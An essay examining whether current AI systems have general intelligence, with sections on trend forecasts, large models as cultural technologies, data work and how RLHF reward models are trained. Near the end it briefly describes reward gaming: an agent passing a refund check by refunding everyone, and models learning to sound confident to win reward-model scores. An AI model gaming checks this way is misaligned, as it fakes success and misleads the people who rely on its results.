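Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* in February 2026 with a more philosophical argument. We judge that other people are intelligent from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and they think the same standard should apply to machines. This is an inference to the best explanation, which Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes as inferring the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Here the evidence is many good answers across many fields, and possible explanations include general intelligence, memorisation and conversational tricks.

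Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, where all four work, explains that they require breadth across several domains and depth within them. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability, since ordinary people would fail most of these conditions. They then sort the evidence into three tiers, which ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* summarises in some detail:

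| Tier | Evidence | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | passing school exams, adequate conversation, simple reasoning | yes |
| Expert level | gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, complex code, dozens of languages, practical planning | yes |
| Superhuman level | revolutionary discoveries, consistently beating the best experts in many fields | no, but general intelligence does not require it |

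The higher tiers make rival explanations less likely. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans. A model could achieve that through charm and evasion, but those would not help it solve an olympiad problem.

Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Chen and colleagues reply that models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems and that training on code improves their reasoning in other areas. They also argue that critics who demand something like Einstein's theory of relativity are setting a standard almost no human could meet.

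This reply works against the crude version of the objection. A subtler version is that models interpolate between examples they have seen but cannot extrapolate beyond them. In the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader points out that this distinction is hard to apply. A model's inputs vary along so many dimensions that almost every new input lies outside the range of the old ones. Models therefore extrapolate all the time under a strict definition, and it is unclear what would count as extrapolation under a looser one. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes another position, rejecting the choice between mere parroting and reasoning that emerges as models grow.

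Another objection is that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues say that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. When asked what happens if you drop a glass and then a pillow on a tile floor, a current model correctly predicts that only the glass will break.

The glass and pillow are a poor example, because a model could have learned the answer from stories about broken glasses. The definition is also rather narrow. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa compares Kepler with Newton. Both could predict the motion of the planets, but only Newton's ideas generalised to new tasks. A model could similarly predict well in one area without having anything like Newton's laws. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part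 1* describes uses of a world model beyond answering counterfactual questions, including explaining why people behave as they do and planning how to respond. Chen and colleagues would need evidence from many unfamiliar situations in which a model has to use the same underlying knowledge in different ways.

Chen and colleagues respond less convincingly to the objection that models need far more data than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two may be equals at chess, but if both had to learn a new game by next month, most people would bet on the faster learner, and learning new things is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi makes a related point. She thinks that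 children and models probably learn in different ways, because a child hears so much less language than a model reads. Even if they do, a different way of learning could still produce general abilities, and Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a model can learn quickly once its expensive training is over.

### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the argument fails at its starting definition. Chen and colleagues begin from the informal definition of a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could, in principle, handle any task made up of typed questions and answers by storing a good reply to every possible input. The people who filled in the table would be intelligent, but nobody would call the table itself intelligent.

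Philosophers call such a machine a "Blockhead" after Ned Block, who discussed it in 1981. Unlike Chollet's table, Maudlin's has no gaps, so it never needs to generalise.

His objection succeeds against the definition. If the table would pass every test and still lack intelligence, then intelligence cannot consist of passing every test. The objection is much weaker against an inference about real systems, because nobody could build the table. Even a table that covered only 100-word prompts, with ten sensible choices for each word, would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model fits in a data centre, so it cannot store every answer and has to exploit regularities that cover many cases.

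There is some direct evidence of this. *Against LLM Reductionism* points to findings that models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to ours. A commenter on Leiter Reports mentions induction heads, small circuits in a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the prompt and continue it the same way, even with material the model has never seen. According to HackerNoon's *Do Large Language Models Have an Internal Understanding of the World*, evidence of internal world models would be critical for answering the charge that language models are Blockheads.

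Maudlin replies that the size of the table does not matter. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large it must be is an open question, and he says we have learned from language models that it can be fairly small. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point Chen and colleagues dispute.

Maudlin has a better argument about background knowledge. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that a piece of fruit is real. It would no longer be enough if you learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so their behaviour is stronger evidence of thought than the same behaviour from a machine. Salvaggio adds that the AI industry has made the philosophers' test a design goal, building systems to produce the signs that observers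 take as evidence of thought.

How much this matters depends on the kind of evidence. Fluent conversation is easy to imitate, so it should count for much less than it seems to, but it is harder to see what imitating a correct proof of a new theorem would mean.

In another reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text already accounts for their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence as well. But knowing how a model was trained and that it outputs one token at a time does not explain why it gets a particular problem right. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Even a full account might not settle whether models are intelligent, because explaining every step by which a mathematician's brain found a proof would not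 show that she lacked intelligence.

### Intelligence, general intelligence and AGI

Chen and colleagues also argue that a system can have general intelligence without a body. They say that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They consider it an anthropocentric bias to require a body.

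Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because their own definition compares machines with humans, so they can hardly object when someone asks machines to do what humans do. He says the alien may be intelligent, but it may not have general intelligence as they define it if it cannot do tasks that involve controlling a body. Will Conner also objects to the shift from "general intelligence" to plain "intelligence". He adds that Hawking was not disembodied and pursued his own goals throughout his life.

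They are right about the shift in meaning. Chen and colleagues could repair the argument by saying that motor control is not a cognitive task, or that it is one of the exceptions "almost all" allows. They would then need to say which other tasks they exclude, and would be left with the more modest conclusion that current models have general intelligence in work people can do through text and images.

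Conner also thinks the point about bodies is about feedback, since an intelligent system must adjust when the world responds in unexpected ways. This objection was stronger against the chatbots of 2023 than it is against current agents, which get error messages and screenshots after each action.

*Turing cycles*, a short reply on a philosophy blog, points out that the argument also slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Chen and colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but many people use "AGI" to mean something close to superintelligence, so the headline suggests more than the article argues for. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities. If that is right, AI may have it in some respects and not in others.

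### The argument from trends

Someone can reject all of this and still think that AGI is on the way. The argument from trends needs no verdict on current systems. It runs as follows:

1. Each generation of systems handles more kinds of task than the one before.
2. The length of task that systems complete without help has also grown.
3. The same methods drive both: more pretraining, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses.
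4. Nobody knows of a barrier that would stop these methods from working.
5. The trend is therefore the best guide to the future, and it leads to systems that can do most of the cognitive work people do.

In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital called agents that work for long stretches "functionally AGI", as Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast* reports. They relied on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend, they expected agents to reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a full day by 2028, a full year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

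Others also treat AGI as gradual but give no dates. The *Levels of AGI* grid divides AGI into a series of grades for classifying systems, but it makes no forecast. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point afterwards, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give a reason to expect gradual progress, drawing on work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. All-or-nothing scoring can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow, even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.98, the score goes from 3% to 59% to 90%.

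Similar arithmetic helps explain how agents become able to finish longer tasks. If a job has n steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of success is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each step right. An agent with 99% accuracy per step finishes 37% of 100-step jobs, and one with 99.9% accuracy finishes 90%. Halving an agent's error rate roughly doubles the length of job it can finish at a given success rate, so steady gains in accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length. Real agents can often notice and undo a mistake, which helps them further.

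Each premise could still be false. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" for AI systems that far exceed people at some tasks and fall far below them at others. Such a system could become good at more tasks without ever losing its serious weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on her criticism of the idea that AI moves in a line from narrow to general to superhuman. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related objection that better benchmark results do not show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the benchmarks do not test for all of them.

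Task length can mislead too. A thermostat works unaided for years, so long independent work means little unless the work is varied and difficult. How long an agent can work alone also depends on the success rate required. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that independent working time falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. If every step carried the same risk of error, the time would fall only about threefold, not tenfold. Accumulated errors therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the agent probably fails some jobs for reasons that have little to do with their length.

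The argument may depend most on its premise about shared methods. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits mathematics and code, but not jobs whose goals are too vague for a program to check the result. 吴 sees this pattern in the results of Astra, which approaches or exceeds human performance when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but often fails when the process is long and the aim uncertain. If training on code improves reasoning elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues say, the gains should spread to jobs with vague goals. If the transfer is weak, progress could continue for years in checkable work but stall elsewhere.

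Critics have proposed several barriers. Yann LeCun, for example, thinks predicting tokens is the wrong foundation. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, replies that a language model is already a very limited world model, whose states are sequences of tokens and whose only action is to add another token. Researchers could therefore widen the range of states and actions gradually, without starting again. This shows that language models and broader world models belong to one family, but not that training will succeed at every stage.

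Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is another candidate. Huxiu notes that Astra invented its own notation to cope with unfamiliar environments but discarded it after each task, so nothing accumulated. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten disagree about how serious this is. One suspects that cost and convenience are holding companies back more than any technical limit. Another thinks that reinforcement learning cannot turn a system that began by imitating text into a continual learner, and that a continual learner has to be trained as one from the start.

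The premise has little expert support. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI, according to ZDNet Korea. The survey predates Astra, and companies have since done more than scale up. Chen and colleagues also complain that after each success, sceptics retreat and predict that models will fail at the next step. The sceptics' record is a good reason to doubt the next confident claim of a barrier, but it cannot show that no barrier exists.

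Even if all four premises hold, the dates are fragile. If H₀ is the length of task that systems can do now and d is the doubling time, the length after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Going from a working day to a working year of 250 days takes about eight doublings. At seven months each, that is just under five years. If the doubling time stretched to 14 months, it would take more than nine. METR has since estimated a faster pace for recent models, which would bring the dates forward. Grady and Huang's forecast requires nearly 15 doublings to get from a day to a century, and a trend is a much better guide to the next two or three doublings than to the next 15.

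### Whether intelligence needs agency

Chen and colleagues agree that language models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that a system that always answered accurately would be intelligent even if, like the Oracle of Delphi, it spoke only when asked a question. Johnson reports that they think growing autonomy makes responsible design more urgent but does not add to the systems' intelligence.

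For Grady and Huang, by contrast, long-running agents are the reason to speak of AGI at all, and OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI is already here, longer independent work makes systems more useful and perhaps more dangerous, but it cannot be the main sign of progress towards AGI.

Conner thinks the oracle comparison is far too quick. He writes on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues respond that we should not confuse intelligence with autonomy, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner is right that neither point shows a system could have *general* intelligence without autonomy, although he does not himself argue that autonomy is required.

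A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that general intelligence includes competence in open-ended situations, where nobody has specified what to do and a system must work out for itself what is worth doing. If a user has to decide, then in the commenter's view the general intelligence belongs to the user and the system is a versatile tool. Another commenter replies that reasoning models already appear to set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. Researchers such as Cédric Colas have also studied agents that develop their own goals. On this view, the technology does not rule such agents out, but companies avoid building them because they want their models to behave predictably, and a model that developed its own goals would be a serious safety risk.

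The argument for autonomy conflates the ability to set goals within a broad assignment with the ability to choose one's own ultimate goals. An employee asked to shorten a hospital's waiting times has to decide what to investigate, whom to ask and when to drop a plan that isn't working, but she doesn't need to have chosen hospitals as her purpose in life. Open-ended work requires the first ability, which a system could have even if every assignment came from someone else. Chen and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that general intelligence does not require self-chosen ultimate goals.

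Failures on long tasks are harder for them to dismiss. A harness turns an oracle into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next step. An oracle that had a full record of events so far and answered well every time would finish long projects. If a model in the same position loses track of the goal or repeats a failed plan, some of its answers were bad. Those answers are evidence about its intelligence, even by the oracle standard, unless the harness left out information the model needed.

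In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig discussed a test, proposed by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. They thought models that could reliably plan and carry out such a project were probably imminent. Three years later, Huxiu describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave uncritically and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one shop, but the decisions were bad whether or not the AI had any desire to run it.

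## The case that large models are a way of using human culture

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models let people use information that other people have accumulated, and so belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They think it is a mistake to treat a language model as a candidate for intelligence, as both the critics and the optimists do when they disagree about how well it qualifies. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher, wrote the article with the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. It appeared in *Science* in March 2025.

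On this view, large models can still be important, since print changed the world without being an intelligent agent. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), Gopnik tells the economist Tyler Cowen that a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent, but that a new kitten probably won't change the world much.

### Prices and cover letters

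In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from person to person, as writing and sound recording do. A social technology organises relations among people, often strangers, and the standard example is a market.

Farrell and colleagues take their account of market prices from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose a flood closes a large copper mine. The price of copper rises, and a plumber a thousand miles away switches to plastic pipe without hearing about the flood. The price compresses a vast number of facts about mines, factories and customers into one figure that the plumber can act on. This representation is *lossy*, meaning that it is incomplete and selective, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original facts. A price rise after a flood looks the same as one during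 a building boom. Some facts, such as the harm from carbon emissions, may never enter the price unless a government taxes the emissions.

A large model is lossy in the same sense. Its weights summarise the patterns in an enormous body of text but lose much of the detail. The article borrows the writer Ted Chiang's comparison with a JPEG, a compressed image file. But people can do more with this summary than with a library catalogue. They can ask a model to rewrite ornate prose in plain language, or to add flowery metaphors to a simple argument.

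According to Farrell and colleagues, a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in a relationship, mediated by the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. The model has learned from all those letters how a cover letter usually goes, and it fits the applicant's details into that pattern. Shalizi notes that people with the right access can trace some of these contributions using influence functions, which estimate how much a particular training document affected a particular output.

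The example suits the thesis unusually well, since most cover letters follow a formula. Shalizi generalizes the point with the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. Millions of people have learned the alphabet, though few could have invented it. Shalizi expects large models to supply stored intellect rather than creative intelligence.

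The recent history of AI fits this view. Ted Underwood, a literary scholar, points out that progress over the past decade came from models that learned to imitate huge collections of text and images, rather than from discovering some core of intelligence. But knowing how a system acquired its abilities is not enough to establish what they are now.

### Why a summary would not be an agent

Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, since human brains do, but they regard large models as fundamentally different from such agents.

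Shalizi explains why in statistical terms. Pretraining uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing weights that make the training text as probable as possible. Suppose a certain question comes up many times in that text, and people answer it correctly 60% of the time. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of q and the wrong one 1 − q, its average score is

S(q) = 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)

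The score S is highest, at about −0.67, when q = 0.6, where the model is right as often as the people it learned from. More confidence in the truth lowers the score, to about −0.98 at q = 0.9. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true. This helps explain why Farrell and colleagues say that models have no conception of truth and falsity.

A prompt then selects part of what the model has learned, and the output is a sample of the text likely to follow that prompt. If a user tells a model to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks this is quite different from being an agent, and says models do not have goals even in the way a thermostat does.

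### Imitation and innovation

The psychological part of the thesis predates the *Science* article. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compare models with children and argue that models are good at passing on what people already know but limited in discovering anything new. Farrell, in a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), says this is because models have no direct contact with the world, only with what people have written about it.

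One of their experiments had two tasks about tools. In the innovation task, someone needs to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot would work, because you can trace around its base. In the imitation task, the question is which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer is the ruler. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models, three from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google. The table gives approximate rates of expected answers for the people and for the best and worst models.

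| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Text-davinci-003 scored 9%, far below the 33% expected from random guessing, probably because the familiar association led it to choose the wrong object. This is what the theory predicts. GPT-4's result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because OpenAI released it only about four months after text-davinci-003 and it scored within ten points of the children. The task also requires less innovation than its name suggests, since people have written plenty about the shape of teapots and a model can find the answer by combining facts it has read.

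Causal learning is a better test of discovery. Gopnik and other psychologists study it with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. A child has to find out which blocks work and whether the box needs one or two at once. No one can learn the rule from reading, because the experimenter chooses it. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Kosoy and colleagues gave Google's LaMDA model tasks from developmental psychology. Its answers resembled children's on social understanding but were very different on causal reasoning.

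In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen and colleagues tested newer models on the blicket task. Models from several families reliably worked out the rule when any one of the right blocks was enough to activate the box. They struggled when the box needed two together, even if the evidence for that rule was just as good. Human adults have a similar bias. Gopnik told Cowen that children are better than scientists at problems with unusual outcomes, because experienced people reasonably require more evidence before they change their minds. The models' failure is a weakness in discovery, but adults share it, so it is poor evidence that the models lack human intelligence.

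Yiu and colleagues tested models only up to GPT-4 in their tool experiment, so it cannot show how current models would do. They also thought that a system capable of innovation would need something like a child's active, embodied curiosity, according to Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task*. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the active part of that curiosity, because working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is hard to describe as passing on what other people have written.

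### People also inherit their intelligence

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success as a species less to individual cleverness than to an inherited stock of know-how. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern, as the local Yandruwandha people did, but left out preparation steps that make it safe. They could not replace the knowledge that local people had built up over generations with anything they worked out themselves, and Burke and Wills died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

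Farrell and colleagues accept that people depend on culture too, and call the ability to learn from others "arguably the secret of human evolutionary success". A mathematician who had to start without any inherited mathematics would not get far either. Dependence on culture therefore cannot be what separates people from models. The difference must lie in what people do with their inheritance. Farrell and colleagues say that people also add to it, and without that innovation there would be no point in imitation.

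Big Think illustrates the idea with a world in which only birds can fly, where a language model asked to devise a flying machine would never come up with an aeroplane. The history of the real aeroplane supports both sides, because the Wright brothers needed what earlier experimenters had learned but also had to test it themselves. They started with other people's glider designs and published figures for lift. When their own gliders performed worse than the figures implied, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and tested about 200 wing shapes.

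Chen and colleagues reply to critics who ask for an Einstein that few people ever do anything comparable to Einstein's work. If general intelligence requires only everyday discoveries, such as working out why a door sticks, a model with the right tools might qualify.

### Whether a technology can be an agent

The thesis also wrongly treats "technology" and "agent" as mutually exclusive descriptions. A guide dog is the product of breeding and training, and its owner uses it to get around. It also perceives its surroundings, pursues a goal and changes course when something blocks the way. Even if a language model connects its user with earlier writers, that does not show that it cannot pursue a goal.

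A story Shalizi tells about the beginnings of AI makes this harder to rule out. In January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to run their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, but their computer had not arrived. They gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each person carried out one subroutine or supplied part of the memory. Together they proved theorems, though no one had to understand a whole proof. Shalizi uses the story to show how closely a social organisation can resemble an information-processing system. It also shows that a group can do things that none of its members is doing alone, so knowing that a model's parts came from people does not tell us what the whole model can do.

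### Training on tasks and using tools

Farrell and colleagues say that scaling (giving current designs more data and computing power) will not turn large models into agents. The claim is narrow because developers also train models on tasks, which changes what the models learn to do.

In the earlier example, people answered a question correctly 60% of the time, and pretraining led the model to do the same. Suppose the developer then adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is q, the model's probability of answering correctly, so it is highest at q = 1. This training pushes the model away from what people usually write and towards the right answer. Shalizi partly anticipates this in a footnote, which says that developers can deliberately train a model towards a distribution different from that of its training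 text, and that the possibilities are huge. His description of models as devices for reproducing the distribution of human text therefore fits pretraining much better than the finished product.

Reinforcement learning still depends heavily on people. It can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces, and pretraining on human text makes good answers likely enough to come up. People also choose most of the tasks and decide what counts as success.

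Tools weaken the claim that models have no direct contact with the world. A coding agent that reads an error message, changes its program and tries again is running a small experiment. In *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, Carrigan (2026) describes how he tried such agents for two weeks and found they could conceive and carry out projects from minimal instructions. He came away much less certain that AGI was nonsense. This is one user's impression, but he began as a sceptic.

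Cowen raised a similar objection with Gopnik in October 2025, saying that the *Science* article had ignored reasoning models, which can prove some theorems. Gopnik replied that these work the same way as other models. The web is full of worked solutions, she said, and a model can find the pattern in the steps and reproduce it elsewhere. She compared this to a child using a formula for multiplication.

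Her reply explains where a model first gets its methods, but it leaves out the rewards, which can favour a sequence of steps that nobody has written down. Much of human mathematicians' work also consists of applying known methods to new problems. Gopnik said a system would impress her if it designed experiments and learned something about the world that the people around it did not know. Cowen thought AI was already doing this in biology.

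### The 2026 version

Farrell and Shalizi restated the thesis in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". This wording suggests the stronger form of agency, which OpenAI's definition of AGI does not clearly require.

The essay is mainly about how AI will change institutions. Its central idea is the *coarse-graining*, a simplified description that keeps some features of a complex situation and discards the rest. Macaques make one when they exchange signals of submission. These signals let them predict who would win a fight without remembering every previous fight. Language models are coarse-grainings of their training text.

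Such simplifications can create winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to sell it at a higher grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated but struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was rigged against them. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI, with the added difficulty that nobody knows exactly what a model leaves out.

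They also claim that a developer who trains a statistical model to do well on average accepts worse results in rare situations to get better results in common ones. If an agency uses a model to summarise thousands of public comments, the summary will probably capture the main complaints but may miss the one comment that reports a problem nobody had considered. Researchers could test this by planting such comments among ordinary ones and comparing models with human readers.

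In their essay, Farrell and Shalizi say little about training on tasks, mentioning it only as later processing that makes models seem more natural and lets them do more complex work. They give two reasons to doubt that language models can run a bureaucracy. First, the models are not optimisers. An optimiser adjusts their weights during training, but the finished model does not itself search for the best way to achieve a goal. Second, they cite Hägele and colleagues for the claim that models tend to become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning, in ways that scaling cannot readily solve.

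The first reason is an odd argument against agency, because the essay builds on Simon's view that people do not optimise either. They have limited time and attention, so they "satisfice", or settle for something good enough, but a manager who does this is still an agent. The second reason is about reliability, and better results on long tasks would weaken it.

Farrell and Shalizi add that AI's coarse-grainings will be lossy even if someone builds something close to AGI. This is probably true, but by their own account no organism grasps its environment in full detail, so lossiness cannot distinguish machines from people. Lossiness does limit what anyone should expect AGI to achieve. Orders get distorted on their way down a bureaucracy, but officials also have to choose between goals that have no common measure. The US War Production Board, for example, had to weigh the needs of the war against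 those of civilians, and a more intelligent board would have faced the same choice. Enthusiasts who want AGI to replace civil servants tend to assume that distorted orders are the main problem.

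## The human work behind AI systems

A chatbot's cover letter depends on the work of paid raters as well as earlier letter writers. Farrell and colleagues say that tens of thousands of people rate model outputs. They also argue that the models' success rests more on libraries, the web and human judgement than on clever algorithms. Yang (2026) argues in *An AI job boom?* that companies pass the tasks machines do badly to marginalised workers, who then do supposedly automated work.

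According to the labour argument, much of what looks like machine intelligence is *data work*, the paid human work that produces, labels, ranks or checks material for AI systems. The strength of the argument depends a good deal on when people do the work, because having helped to train a system last year is different from typing its answers now.

### From raw text to a working product

Most people who wrote the text used in pretraining did so for other reasons, and AI developers didn't pay them. Engineers choose which collections to use, delete duplicates and filter out what they don't want. An automatic filter has to learn from examples, so contractors read and label passages.

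From late 2021, workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which wanted the labels for a detector that would keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. TIME reported in January 2023 that their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. OpenAI's contract set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs.

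Labelling images is similar but slower. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has done it since 2018, told AFP (2025) that labellers have to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and trace their outlines. He said nobody provided mental health support.

Once a model can predict text, people write examples of good answers and rank the model's own attempts. Developers also increasingly want specialists to define good work in their fields. Ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project run by the data company Mercor, in which several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

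Such a list is called a *rubric*, and a developer can turn it into a score. Suppose a lawyer writes three criteria for a letter to a landlord:

- it cites the right law (5 points)
- it states a deadline (3 points)
- it stays polite (2 points)

A second model reads each letter and marks which criteria it meets. A polite letter that cites the right law but omits the deadline gets 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7. The lawyer writes the rubric once, and the second model can apply it to thousands of attempts.

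Engineers build imitation shops, inboxes and accounting systems where agents can practise. Each has tasks and a program that checks the result. If the task is to refund one customer, the program has to confirm that this customer got the money and that nobody else did. Without the second check, an agent could pass by refunding everyone. People have to find and fix gaps like this.

People also test the finished model by trying to provoke harmful answers, reading real conversations or comparing its work with a professional's, as the judges of the Remote Labor Index do. After release, some products still depend on staff to check uncertain results or take over when the system gets stuck.

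### How a rater's choice becomes a reward

Most people can read two explanations and say which is clearer, even though a formula for clarity is hard to write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a score used to train the model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

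OpenAI researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that the model gave to the same prompt. A single ranking of nine answers gave the researchers 36 pairwise comparisons to use as data.

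The researchers used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things by paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into a prediction about a rater:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. The probability of choosing either answer depends only on the gap between the scores, so equal scores give each answer a 50% chance.

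Suppose someone asks why bread rises. Answer A is that yeast gives off gas, which the dough traps. Answer B, which is longer, is that flour expands when it gets warm. A rater prefers A, but the untrained reward model scores B higher. The training program changes the reward model's weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice.

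| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Score of B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Gap, A minus B | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Predicted chance that the rater prefers A | 38% | 67% |
| Loss | 0.97 | 0.40 |

A real training step is much smaller than this and draws on many comparisons. Raters also disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If three in four raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the formula predicts 75%, which requires a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap reflects how one-sided the raters' opinions are. If most raters believed the story about flour, the reward model would learn to favour it.

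In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is, on average,

reward − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

where p_old is the probability that the model gave to an answer before this step, and p_new is the probability it gives now. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, and β sets its strength.

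Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the model starts out equally likely to give either. With the gap of 0.7 from the table and β = 0.5, the best result multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or about 4, so the model gives A 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^7, or about 1,100, and the model gives A 99.9% of the time.

A weak penalty is risky because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement. In one experiment, InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted only about 70% of the choices made by raters whose judgements were not in their training data. A language model trained hard to raise its reward score will tend to produce answers that score well for bad reasons, such as sounding confident.

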